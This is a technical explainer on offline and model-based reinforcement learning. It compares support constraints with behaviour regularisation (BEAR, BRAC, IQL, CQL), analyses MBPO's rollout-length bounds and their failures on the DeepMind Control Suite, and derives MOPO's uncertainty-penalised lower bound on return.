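The kernel k is 1 for identical actions and falls as the distance between actions grows. The actor maximises the lowest of several Q-estimates while keeping the average MMD below 0.05.

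With unlimited samples, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the constraint would apply to how often the policy takes each action. BEAR loosens the constraint by estimating the MMD from small samples. In simulations with up to about ten samples from a normal distribution, Kumar and colleagues found that the MMD was slightly lower for a uniform distribution over the same range than for another batch from the same normal distribution, so the small-sample MMD does not penalize a flatter distribution.

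It is less tolerant of a policy that always takes one action. Suppose the ten actions are evenly spaced from −0.9 to 0.9, and MMD² is estimated from five samples of each distribution with a Laplacian kernel of width 20, a setting that BEAR used. The expected estimate is about 0.013 for a policy that copies the data, 0.023 for one that always takes an action next to the centre, and 0.061 for one that always takes an action at the edge. All three exceed the squared limit, 0.0025. BEAR partly makes up for this by sampling several actions from its actor and executing the one with the highest Q, as BCQ does.

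On a million transitions from partly trained policies, BEAR consistently outperformed BCQ, whose scores often stayed close to those of behavior cloning. BEAR also learned from random data, where BCQ did poorly. To test the choice of constraint, Kumar and colleagues replaced the MMD with KL divergence. The KL version worked well on HalfCheetah but did worse than the MMD version on Hopper and Walker2d, even after extensive tuning.

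### BRAC and TD3+BC: penalties for leaving the data

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, came to a different conclusion. Their framework, BRAC, trains the actor to maximise

E[Q(s, a)] − αD(π(· | s), β(· | s)),

where D is a divergence and α sets its weight. This is behaviour regularisation, and language-model training often uses a KL penalty of the same kind. An optional "value penalty" also subtracts αD at the next state from the critic's target, which discourages actions that lead to states where the policy would depart from the data.

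Wu and colleagues compared MMD, two ways of computing KL, and Wasserstein distance on four simulated robots, and none consistently outperformed the others. They also briefly tried two divergences designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit. When they ran BEAR with its recommended limit, the weight on the constraint kept rising during training, which implied that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect applying a strong penalty, so its good results are weak evidence about support constraints themselves.

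This does not settle whether the distinction matters. Each BRAC dataset came from one partly trained policy with added noise, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the noise varied the states more than the actions within any one state. If so, the case of ten good and bad alternatives would rarely arise. Tuning may explain some of the disagreement with BEAR, because KL looked worse than MMD with settings that suited MMD. They chose each method's settings by its score in the real environment, which an offline agent can't do.

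TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a cloning term to TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics. Its actor maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the logged action and λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as BRAC's actor penalty with squared error as the divergence. Despite its simplicity, it scored a total of 979.3 on fifteen D4RL datasets, against 595.3 for cloning, and it trained in 39 minutes where CQL took over four hours. On halfcheetah-random, however, it scored 10.2, well below the 30.5 that SAC reached with no protection at all.

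Minimising squared error moves the policy towards the average logged action, which may not appear in the data. If half the logged actions are −1 and half are +1, choosing 0 gives a mean squared error of 1, while choosing either logged action gives 2. Q-values can also diverge under mild assumptions even when the policy update is regularised, as *BRAC+* (2021) proves.

### IQL: learning only from logged actions

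Implicit Q-learning (IQL) computes its Bellman targets without asking the policy for an action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit a state value V(s) to the Q-values of logged actions by minimising

E[w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²],

where w is τ if Q(s, a) is at least V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise. They then train Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s'). With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average over logged actions. Raising τ makes it costlier to underestimate a good action than to overestimate a bad one, so V moves towards the best logged value. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value of any action in the support.

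IQL applies a support constraint in the limit as τ approaches 1, but at practical settings V still depends on how often each action appears in the data. For the ten actions above, V is 0.21 at τ = 0.7, 0.5 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99, and only τ = 1 would give the maximum of 1. Values of τ near 1 are harder to train with, and Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for the walking robots and 0.9 for mazes.

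IQL obtains its policy in a separate step that clones the logged actions, weighting each by exp[η(Q(s, a) − V(s))], where η controls how strongly the policy favours high-value actions. This regularises the policy towards the data, since if two actions have equal value, one that is twice as common gets twice the probability. In the example, the best action gets a probability of 69% at η = 3 and over 99.9% at η = 10. InAC, an algorithm described in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization*, divides the weight by β(a | s), which cancels the action frequencies and leaves only the support constraint.

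IQL's policy is a normal distribution, so after deployment it can still produce actions between the logged ones. IQL's protection against unlogged actions applies to value training, where errors would otherwise build up through bootstrapping.

### CQL: lowering the values instead

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) forbids no action. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's usual loss:

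α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]).

The distribution μ gives more probability to actions with high current value estimates. Minimising this term lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of logged ones. It only lowers the value of an overrated action that is missing from the data, but pushes the value of a good logged action both down and up. COMBO, a later algorithm, applies the same idea to data from a dynamics model.

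With a large enough α, CQL's estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on the true value. Apart from sampling error, the deduction at each state is α times the average of π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1 over the policy's actions. The deduction is zero for a policy that copies the data, but 9α for one that always takes the best of the ten actions, even though that action is in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this average as the Pearson χ² divergence between π and β. CQL is therefore closer to behaviour regularisation than to a support constraint, although it works through the value estimates and a large enough reward can outweigh the deduction.

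### The estimate of what the data contain

A constraint based on the data is only as good as the algorithm's representation of the data. According to *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), support-constrained methods depend on either a learned density or a learned sampler of logged actions. BCQ's sampler is a VAE, and BEAR fits a normal distribution squashed to the range of allowed actions. IQL and CQL have no separate behaviour model, but their networks still generalise from logged actions to similar ones.

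A simple model of the logged actions can exclude good actions and admit bad ones at the same time. Suppose 90% of the logged actions are −1 and 10% are +1, and +1 is better. A normal distribution fitted to these data has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. It gives the unlogged action −0.2 about 55 times the density of the logged action +1. Any density threshold low enough to admit +1 also admits every action between −1 and +1.

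Diffusion and flow models can represent separate clusters of actions with empty space between them. A diffusion model turns random noise into an action by removing the noise in stages, and a flow model learns a velocity field that carries the noise to an action over several steps. It is difficult to train such a model to produce high-value actions because the training signal has to pass back through every step. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this is often unstable and computationally intensive.

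*Flow Q-Learning* (2025) avoids it by training a flow model F purely to clone the data, together with a separate policy μ that produces an action in one step. Given the same noise z, the policy maximises

Q(s, μ(s, z)) − α‖μ(s, z) − F(s, z)‖².

This is again behaviour regularisation. To take the best of ten actions every time, μ would have to depart from F on nine out of ten draws of z. DSRL, which *floq* (2025) describes as an improvement on Flow Q-learning, instead learns which noise to feed into a cloned diffusion model. The policy can then take only actions that the behaviour model can produce, but it can take them at any frequency, so this is a support constraint. It also depends heavily on the model, since the policy can learn to choose unusual noise for which the model's output is wrong. BCQ clips its noise to reduce this risk.

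Recent tests mostly use OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, because D4RL had become too easy by 2024, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026). On six OGBench tasks, *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average of 68 for its one-step flow method, 63 for SORL and 47 for Flow Q-learning. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.6 percentage points over Flow Q-learning, and 31 points on a giant maze.

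These gains are large, but each comes from the paper that proposed the winning method. The methods compared also all use flow models, so the results mainly show that how an algorithm improves on a cloned policy matters once the behaviour model is expressive. EMaQ's comparison of a VAE with an autoregressive model is still better evidence on the behaviour model itself. An expressive policy also doesn't correct bad value estimates. *Q-Flow* performed poorly on two hard manipulation tasks, probably because its value estimates for sequences of actions were inaccurate.

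A model that captures rare good actions will also capture rare mistakes. If a demonstrator slips once in a thousand tries, the slip is in the support. A method that allows free choice within the support, like the one in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), then relies entirely on a value estimate based on very few examples to avoid repeating the slip. A KL penalty would also discourage it, because a policy that always repeated the slip would have a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the demonstrator's policy. Behaviour regularisation is therefore safer when rare actions are mostly errors, but a support constraint is better when they include the best ones.

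### Combining pieces of logged trajectories

Like BCQL, these methods can join the start of one trajectory to the better ending of another, which is called "stitching". Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated it in a U-shaped maze with one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A one-step method, which learns the behaviour policy's values and improves on them once, produced values that faded quickly with distance from the goal because most trajectories wandered, while IQL's values were close to optimal.

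They found the same difference on D4RL's mazes for a four-legged robot:

| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze | Total over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 54.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.2 |
| One-step | 64.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 125.3 |
| TD3+BC | 78.6 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 74.0 | 61.2 | 15.8 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 87.5 | 71.2 | 39.6 | 378.0 |

The data for the larger mazes contain few or no trajectories that go efficiently from start to goal, so an agent has to assemble a route. On the walking robots, whose data include many near-optimal trajectories, the one-step method scored 684.6 in total, almost as high as IQL's 692.4. TD3+BC bootstraps repeatedly, as IQL does, but still failed in the large maze. This may be because logged actions at a junction point in several directions, and squared error pulls the policy towards their average.

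Stitching works only where the trajectories meet. In continuous problems they rarely share an exact state, so the Q-network has to treat nearby states as equivalent, which is wrong if a wall runs between them. If no logged transition connects the two halves of a maze, nothing in the data would lead a method of this family to prefer the action that crosses between them. Under IQL's theorem, even a perfect result is only the best value achievable with actions in the support. To judge an action that nobody logged, an agent must either try it or predict its outcome with a dynamics model.

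## Why does MBPO run its model for only a few steps?

A dynamics model can predict the outcome of an untried action, but its predictions get worse the longer it runs on its own output. MBPO therefore keeps each run short and starts it from a real state. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO for online learning, where the aim is to reduce the number of real steps an agent needs. New data will eventually correct the model's errors about promising actions, and short rollouts limit the effect of those errors until then.

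### The training loop

MBPO trains in epochs of 1,000 real steps. At the start of each epoch, it fits its model to the real transitions in the replay buffer.

1. The agent takes an action in the environment and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. MBPO draws 400 states at random from the buffer.
3. From each of these states, the current policy chooses actions and the model predicts their outcomes for k steps. The imagined transitions go into a second buffer.
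4. The actor and critic make 20 to 40 updates, mostly on imagined transitions.

MBPO's model is an ensemble of seven neural networks. Each takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for the reward and for every component of the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, appears as differences between the networks, because each one trains on its own random resample of the transitions. MBPO picks one network at random for every imagined step, so a policy gains little from a mistake that only one network makes. MBPO does not measure how much the networks' predictions differ, and it does not lower any rewards.

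The actor and critic follow SAC, which gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions varied. SAC normally makes about one update per real step, because many more updates on the same data tend to destabilise the critic. With k = 1, MBPO adds 400 imagined transitions for every real one, and this new data lets it update far more often. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imagined transitions often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times in the training data, and the real ones are still essential for checking the model's bias. If 95% of the data is imagined, a batch of 256 transitions contains about 243 imagined ones and 13 real ones.

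### Starting from the middle of an episode

An episode on the standard robot tasks lasts up to 1,000 steps. If every simulated trajectory began at the start of an episode, the model would have to run for hundreds of steps before the agent could train on late states. Several earlier algorithms worked this way, and their designers tested them on shortened versions of the tasks because the model's errors compounded so badly.

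MBPO uses branched rollouts instead, which start from states in the replay buffer. The buffer holds states from every stage of an episode, so a five-step rollout can begin at step 700 without the model having to predict the first 699. The agent still accounts for later rewards because the Bellman target for each model-generated transition includes the critic's estimate of them. The model therefore has to predict only k steps, however long the task is. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), separating the rollout length from the task horizon makes the penalty for model error tractable. The survey traces the idea to Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990 and which used a table where MBPO uses neural networks. Dyna's model-generated experience corresponds to branched rollouts with k = 1.

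A drawback of branching is that rollouts start from states visited by earlier policies, and the current policy might mostly visit different ones. A longer rollout lets the current policy move towards the states it would actually visit, but it also adds more steps at which the model can be wrong.

### Three bounds on the return

Janner and colleagues analyse this trade-off with bounds on how far a policy's real return η can fall below its return in the model. They measure differences between probability distributions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Two quantities enter the first bounds:

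- ε_m is the model's error on the old data. It is the average distance between the real and predicted outcomes over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the time step where that average is largest.
- ε_π is the change in the policy. It is the distance between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the data-collecting policy, taken at the state where they differ most.

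Theorem 4.1 covers rollouts that run through the model from the start of an episode. If η̂ is the return in the model and r_max the largest possible reward, then

η ≥ η̂ − [2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)].

If a policy's return under the model improves by more than the bracket, its return in the real environment is guaranteed to improve too. But the bracket is usually very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, yet the bracket is about 598 even when ε_m and ε_π are both only 0.01.

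Theorem 4.2 covers branched rollouts. The analysis treats each one as a trajectory that follows the old policy in the real environment up to a branch point, and then the new policy in the model for k steps:

η ≥ η_branch − 2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)].

The terms with γᵏ come from using the old policy before the branch, and they shrink as the branch gets longer. The term with k comes from running the model, and it grows. At γ = 0.99 the bracket equals

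10,000γᵏε_π + 200ε_π + 100k(ε_m + 2ε_π).

Going from k = 0 to k = 1 removes 100ε_π from the first term and adds 100ε_m + 200ε_π to the last. Each further step adds the same amount to the last term but removes less from the first. The best rollout length is therefore 0, which means not using the model at all, and this holds for any other γ.

The culprit is the expression ε_m + 2ε_π. It stands for the model's error on the new policy's states, and it assumes that this error may rise by two units for every unit of change in the policy. Theorem 4.3 replaces it with ε_m', the model's actual error on the states that the current policy visits:

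η ≥ η_branch − 2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m'/(1 − γ)].

At γ = 0.99 the bracket is now 10,000γᵏε_π + 100kε_m'. Extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps removes 100γᵏε_π and adds 100ε_m', so the extra step lowers the bracket as long as γᵏ is greater than ε_m'/ε_π. The best k is 11 if ε_m' is 0.9 times ε_π, 69 if it is half of ε_π, and again 0 if it is equal to ε_π or larger.

### Why measurement matters more than the worst case

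Whether to use a model at all thus depends on how fast its error grows as the policy moves away from the data. To measure this, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model and recorded the model's error on each new version. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data. A larger dataset therefore made the model more accurate for policies similar to the original, as well as for the original itself.

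"When to Trust Your Model" approximates the new error as ε_m' ≈ ε_m + cε_π, where c is the measured rate of increase. Suppose ε_m is 0.01 and c is 0.4. For a policy change of 0.02, ε_m' is 0.018, or 0.9 times ε_π, and the best rollout length k is 11. For a change of 0.1, ε_m' is 0.05, or half of ε_π, and the best k is 69. The model is more useful in the second case because the old data are less informative about a policy that has changed more. With the worst-case rate, c = 2, no policy change would justify even one step.

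These numbers illustrate the trade-off, but they don't show how to choose k in practice. The bound is still too loose to guarantee anything at realistic errors. With ε_π = 0.01, ε_m' = 0.005 and k = 69, the deduction is about 169, which is less than the 200 at k = 0 but still more than the highest possible return of 100.

The theory also fits MBPO's test tasks poorly because the simulated robots move deterministically, as Fan and Ramadge (2020) point out in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. When the true outcome is a single point, the total variation distance to any prediction that misses it is 1, however small the miss. The distance is also 1 if the prediction is a normal distribution. If the theory is taken literally, ε_m' is then 1, which ε_π can never exceed, and the best k is 0 after all. The measured growth in model error is a good reason to expect short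 rollouts to help, but the evidence that they do comes from experiments.

### Results on simulated robots

Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with two model-free algorithms, SAC and PPO, and three model-based ones, PETS, STEVE and SLBO. They used the full 1,000-step versions of the standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ran each task five times. MBPO eventually scored about as well as the best model-free algorithms but got there much sooner. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It needed 14 minutes of simulated time on Hopper and 40 on Walker2d.

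Some of MBPO's speed could have come from making more updates per real step. *When to Trust Your Model* tests this by running SAC on Hopper with just as many updates but no model. This version learned slightly faster than ordinary SAC but much more slowly than MBPO, so most of the speedup came from the model-generated data.

The best settings for k varied by task:

| Task | Rollout length k |
|---|---|
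| HalfCheetah, Walker2d, inverted pendulum | 1 throughout |
| Hopper | 1 until epoch 20, rising to 15 by epoch 100 |
| Ant | 1 until epoch 20, rising to 25 by epoch 100 |
| Humanoid | 1 until epoch 20, rising to 25 by epoch 300 |

The schedules begin at 1 because the model has been trained on little data early on. On Hopper, k reaches 8 at epoch 60, halfway through its increase.

On Hopper, MBPO retained much of its advantage when every model rollout was one step long (k = 1), and Janner and colleagues describe this simple version as surprisingly hard to beat. With 500-step rollouts, the model's predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. Rollouts of 200 steps also did worse than shorter ones, even though Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough to run that long. This suggests that a model's predictions can look plausible over a long rollout and still make poor training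 data.

*When to Trust Your Model* also tests using the model to improve the Bellman targets of real transitions, by summing several predicted rewards before adding the critic's value estimate. Here too, a single predicted step was surprisingly competitive. Combining this method with MBPO brought no gain in preliminary tests.

### Did the policy exploit the model?

To look for model exploitation, Janner and colleagues ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment, and found that the returns in the two were highly correlated. They conclude that a policy trained on sufficiently short rollouts may not exploit the model at all. They also replayed a 450-step sequence of real actions through the model 1,000 times. The predictions spread out and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared, which is consistent with the model being reliable only for the first few steps.

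This is limited evidence against model exploitation in general. It concerns one robot, and Janner and colleagues say that their models of the other robots were not necessarily as accurate. The policy also collected data throughout training, so the model could learn from the policy's real behaviour. An offline agent can't collect new data to correct its model in this way. Janner and colleagues also didn't plot the same comparison for a policy trained on long rollouts, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement is due to short rollouts and how much to the ensemble or the fresh data.

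Correlation would not reveal a consistent bias either, because returns that are all 20% too high correlate perfectly with the true ones. Across the tasks, returns in the model tended to be lower than real returns, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. But underestimates can also do harm, as later tests of MBPO on other tasks showed.

### Can rollouts be too short?

The bounds measure only the gap between imagined and real returns, but a policy also has to improve, and very short rollouts might make that harder. Fan and Ramadge study this by giving each branched rollout its own discount factor β, smaller than γ, so that its expected length is 1/(1 − β). With γ = 0.99, the factor that multiplies the model's error is about 9,900 for full rollouts. With β = 0.9, or about ten steps, it drops to 900. The bound also gains a fixed term of 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because short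 and long rollouts visit states with different frequencies. Unlike Janner and colleagues, they prove a version for deterministic environments, using a distance that depends on the size of the prediction error.

Theorem 4.3 of the MBPO paper favours long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect. It has been criticised on the basis of another analysis, in which the error always grows with the length of the branch. The criticism is only partly fair, since a nearly perfect model has little error to accumulate.

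Fan and Ramadge's bound is smallest at β = 0, where each rollout consists of one logged state and the agent optimises only the immediate reward. On a typical robot task, the reward is the current speed minus a penalty for effort. That speed is already fixed, so applying no force maximises the immediate reward, and the robot never starts moving. They conclude that β has to balance model error against policy improvement, and that a value near 0.9 is about right for these tasks.

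This problem is less severe for MBPO than the example suggests. Even at k = 1, its critic uses the full discount factor and estimates the return beyond the imagined step, which is presumably why single-step rollouts worked so well. A longer rollout adds training on the imagined states themselves. The critic's value for the last state of a rollout is used in a training target, but the critic isn't trained on that state, which can cause serious errors in offline learning.

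### Stopping where the model is uncertain

A model may predict ordinary hopping well and falling very poorly, but a schedule for k sets the same rollout length for both at any given time. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, an algorithm that continues each rollout for as long as the networks in the ensemble make similar predictions. MACURA averages the divergence between the predicted distributions of every pair of networks. When the average passes a threshold, it ends the rollout and discards the uncertain transition.

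MACURA sets the threshold from the disagreement on the first step of each rollout, which starts from a real state. It takes the 95th percentile of these values, averages it over all rounds of rollouts so far, and multiplies the average by a factor ξ. The threshold therefore falls as the model improves. Frauenknecht and colleagues also prove a bound for rollouts that stay inside a trusted region. Even there, the possible loss grows roughly with the square of the length when rollouts are short, so they stop every rollout after at most ten steps.

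On the MuJoCo tasks, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO, especially on Ant and Humanoid, and its final scores were often higher than SAC's. Part of the gain came from exploration, because in the main comparison MACURA added random noise to its actions in the real environment and MBPO did not. Without the noise, MACURA did substantially worse on Humanoid. But one common kind of noise made MBPO's training less stable. MACURA also outperformed a variant that used a rule from the earlier algorithm M2AC, which always keeps a fixed share of the least uncertain transitions and so admits bad data whenever most of a batch is bad.

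Training on Humanoid became unstable when ξ was too high, as one would expect, since the policy could then exploit the model. It also became unstable when ξ was too low. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the remaining transitions were too similar and that the critic overfitted to them. If so, being more cautious about the model can also introduce errors, by making the training data less varied.

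Choosing a network at random for every step also has a drawback. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that switching between networks adds variation that the real environment does not have, and that this variation carries into later steps. Its method, Infoprop, tries to remove this epistemic variation from the predictions. Infoprop also tracks how much model error has corrupted the rollout, and ends the rollout when the corruption becomes too great.

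### Failures on the DeepMind Control Suite

These methods all succeeded on much the same set of robots, from a collection called OpenAI Gym. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tried MBPO on fifteen tasks from another collection, the DeepMind Control Suite. The suite uses the same physics engine and includes similar robots, but its rewards, physical parameters and rules for ending an episode differ. MBPO had around a thousand citations by then, yet they found only two earlier studies that had tested it on the suite. One reason may be the computing time required. They estimate that one of their comparisons would have taken over 100 GPU-days with the original code, against about four with their faster version.

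Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that MBPO matched or outperformed SAC on six Gym tasks, as expected. But on six of fifteen Control Suite tasks, it never got better than a random policy, while SAC with the same settings learned. They ran the model for a single step throughout, which is the shortest possible rollout, so compounding error within a rollout cannot explain the failures.

On the failed tasks, the model's one-step predictions were poor even on the data it had trained on. The error stayed above 25% of the size of the correct answer, and on the two hopper tasks it was above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero for everything. On the Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. Increasing the share of model-generated data lowered the scores, and on a task in which a humanoid has to stand up, even a very small share severely reduced performance.

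They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every imagined transition was correct. This let MBPO learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Resetting the actor and critic at regular intervals, a known remedy for networks that lose their ability to learn, helped MBPO on some tasks, but it helped SAC more. They concluded at the time that the gap between MBPO and SAC was fundamental.

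A year later, their follow-up was more optimistic. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its model. The first is that each network learns to predict the next state and the reward together. When the two have very different scales, training does little to correct errors in the reward. On the humanoid task, the model predicted rewards near zero when the real ones were clearly positive. Since 95% of the training data came from the model, the critic learned to assign low values to everything the agent did. This underestimation is the opposite of model exploitation, but it prevented the agent from learning just as effectively.

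Second, MBPO's networks predict the change from one state to the next rather than the next state. This usually makes learning easier, because most quantities change little in one step, but on the humanoid task it made predictions much more uncertain.

The fix is to put rewards and next states on a common scale and to predict the next state directly. Either change alone achieved little. With both, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven Control Suite tasks that the follow-up counts as failures, and it kept its strong results on Gym. MBPO still failed on the two hopper tasks. Removing a contact sensor, whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, let the repaired MBPO match SAC at standing but not at hopping. A normal distribution describes such a signal poorly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in the earlier test MBPO had fallen short of SAC on hopper tasks even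 with a perfect model.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also ran MACURA and M2AC on the humanoid task. M2AC filters out uncertain transitions and lowers the rewards of those it keeps, in proportion to the networks' disagreement. Neither algorithm did better than a random policy until it received the same repair. The test used one task, single-step rollouts and little tuning, but the likely reason applies more widely. All the networks in the ensemble had the same badly scaled training targets, so their predictions could agree on a reward near zero and all be wrong.

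## How does MOPO turn model uncertainty into a lower bound on return?

Short rollouts limit how far a model's errors build up, but they don't steer the agent away from actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. An offline agent also gets no new data to correct those errors. MOPO therefore lowers the imagined reward of each action in proportion to the model's estimated error in predicting its outcome. Yu and colleagues derive the size of this penalty from a bound on the policy's real return. If the error estimates are never too low, the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the policy's real return, so the agent can safely maximise it.

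### How one wrong prediction changes the return

Let η(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment, and η̂(π) its expected return in the model. V^π(s) is the expected real return from state s onwards. After action a in state s, the real environment draws the next state from a distribution T(s, a), and the model draws it from T̂(s, a). The derivation assumes the reward function is known.

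Now let Wⱼ be the expected return when the policy runs in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment after that. W₀ is the real return, and Wⱼ approaches the model return as j grows, so

η̂(π) − η(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + ⋯

The intermediate terms cancel, which is why this result is called the telescoping lemma. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in only one transition, the one out of state sⱼ. The real environment produces it in Wⱼ and the model produces it in Wⱼ₊₁. In both cases the policy then continues in the real environment, where the state it has reached is worth V^π. The difference is therefore γʲ⁺¹ times the average of

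G(s, a) = E[V^π(s') when s' comes from T̂(s, a)] − E[V^π(s') when s' comes from T(s, a)].

Adding up the differences gives Lemma 4.1 of the MOPO paper:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ · Ê[G(s, a)].

Here Ê is a discounted sum over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with weight γᵗ on step t. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so Ê is a total rather than an average.

The lemma is an exact equation, and it concerns states that the policy visits in the model, which the agent can sample as often as it likes. Only G is out of reach, since it depends on the real dynamics and the real value function. The return in the model equals Ê[r(s, a)], so

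η(π) = Ê[r(s, a) − γG(s, a)] ≥ Ê[r(s, a) − γ|G(s, a)|].

The absolute value makes the bound cautious, because it deducts something even where the model is too pessimistic.

### Replacing the value gap with a distance

The next step is to bound |G| without knowing V^π. For any set F of functions on states, the integral probability metric d_F is the largest difference between the average of a function in F under T̂(s, a) and its average under T(s, a). If V^π equals some function in F scaled by at most c, then |G(s, a)| ≤ c · d_F(T̂(s, a), T(s, a)).

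The choice of F determines the distance. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) explain in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that functions with values between −1 and 1 give total variation. Functions whose values at any two states differ by no more than the distance between those states give the Wasserstein distance, and another class gives the maximum mean discrepancy that BEAR uses.

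Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because it only requires bounded rewards. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), so c is set to that bound. The Wasserstein version requires a limit on how quickly the value function changes between nearby states, and an offline agent can't check this.

However, when a robot moves deterministically, total variation has the same drawback here as in MBPO's bounds. Every normal distribution is at the maximum distance from the true dynamics, so a penalty based on the exact distance would be the same for every action and would not help the agent choose between them. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it is smaller when the predictions are closer to the true next state.

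Since T is unknown, the agent also needs an estimate of the distance. Yu and colleagues call u(s, a) an admissible error estimator if it is at least d_F(T̂(s, a), T(s, a)) for every state and action. Setting λ = γc gives the penalised reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Let η̃(π) be the policy's return in the model with these rewards. Combining the steps gives η(π) ≥ η̃(π) for every policy.

### A goal, a pit and a factor of 2

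Suppose an action leads either to a goal worth 10 or to a pit worth 0. The true chance of reaching the goal is 0.7, but the model predicts 0.9. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the return in the model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and the true return is 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. The two distributions differ by 0.2 in total variation. With c = 10, the penalty is 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8, and subtracting it from the model's return gives the true return of 6.3.

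The bound is exact here because the two outcomes have the highest and lowest possible values. If the pit were worth 8, the model would overestimate the return by only 0.36, but the penalty would still be 1.8, because total variation measures how much probability the model has misplaced, regardless of how much that affects the return.

The example also shows that the constant depends on how total variation is defined. One convention takes the largest difference in the probability of any event, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.2 here. The other, which Sriperumbudur and colleagues use, takes the largest difference in the average of any function with values between −1 and 1. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is 0.4 here. The appendix to the MOPO paper treats the two definitions as equal.

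This matters if values can be negative. Suppose the pit is worth −10, so that the return in the model is 7.2 and the true return is 3.6. A penalty of 1.8 leaves 5.4, which is above the true return and so isn't a lower bound. With u = 0.4, the penalty is 3.6, which leaves 3.6, and the bound holds. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) keeps the 0-to-1 convention and includes the factor of 2 in its inequality. If all values lie between 0 and c, the smaller penalty is enough.

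### The trade between gain and risk

A lower bound is useful only if maximising it produces a good policy. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let ε_u(π) = Ê[u(s, a)] be the total estimated error that a policy π meets in the model. Theorem 4.4 states that, for every policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε_u(π).

The proof takes four steps:

1. η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂), because the penalised return is a lower bound.
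2. η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π), because π̂ has the highest penalised return.
3. η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε_u(π), by the definition of the penalty.
4. η̂(π) ≥ η(π) − λε_u(π), because the model can underestimate a policy's return by at most λε_u(π).

The factor of 2 in the theorem is separate from the one in the definition of total variation. It appears because a good policy's estimated return can be lowered twice, once when the model underestimates it and again when the penalty is subtracted. In the original example, suppose the model gives the goal a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. The return in the model is 4.5, and the penalty lowers it to 2.7, which is 3.6 below the true value of 6.3. If another policy that is well covered by the logged data returns 5 with no model error, the agent chooses that policy and loses 1.3 in true return.

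The penalty prevents mistakes when the model is too optimistic. Suppose the model's probability of reaching the goal is again 0.9, and the well-logged alternative returns 7. Without the penalty, the agent chooses the action that leads to the goal or the pit, which has an estimated return of 8.1 but an actual average return of 6.3. The penalty lowers the estimate to 6.3, so the agent takes the alternative. If the alternative returned only 5, the agent would still choose the risky action.

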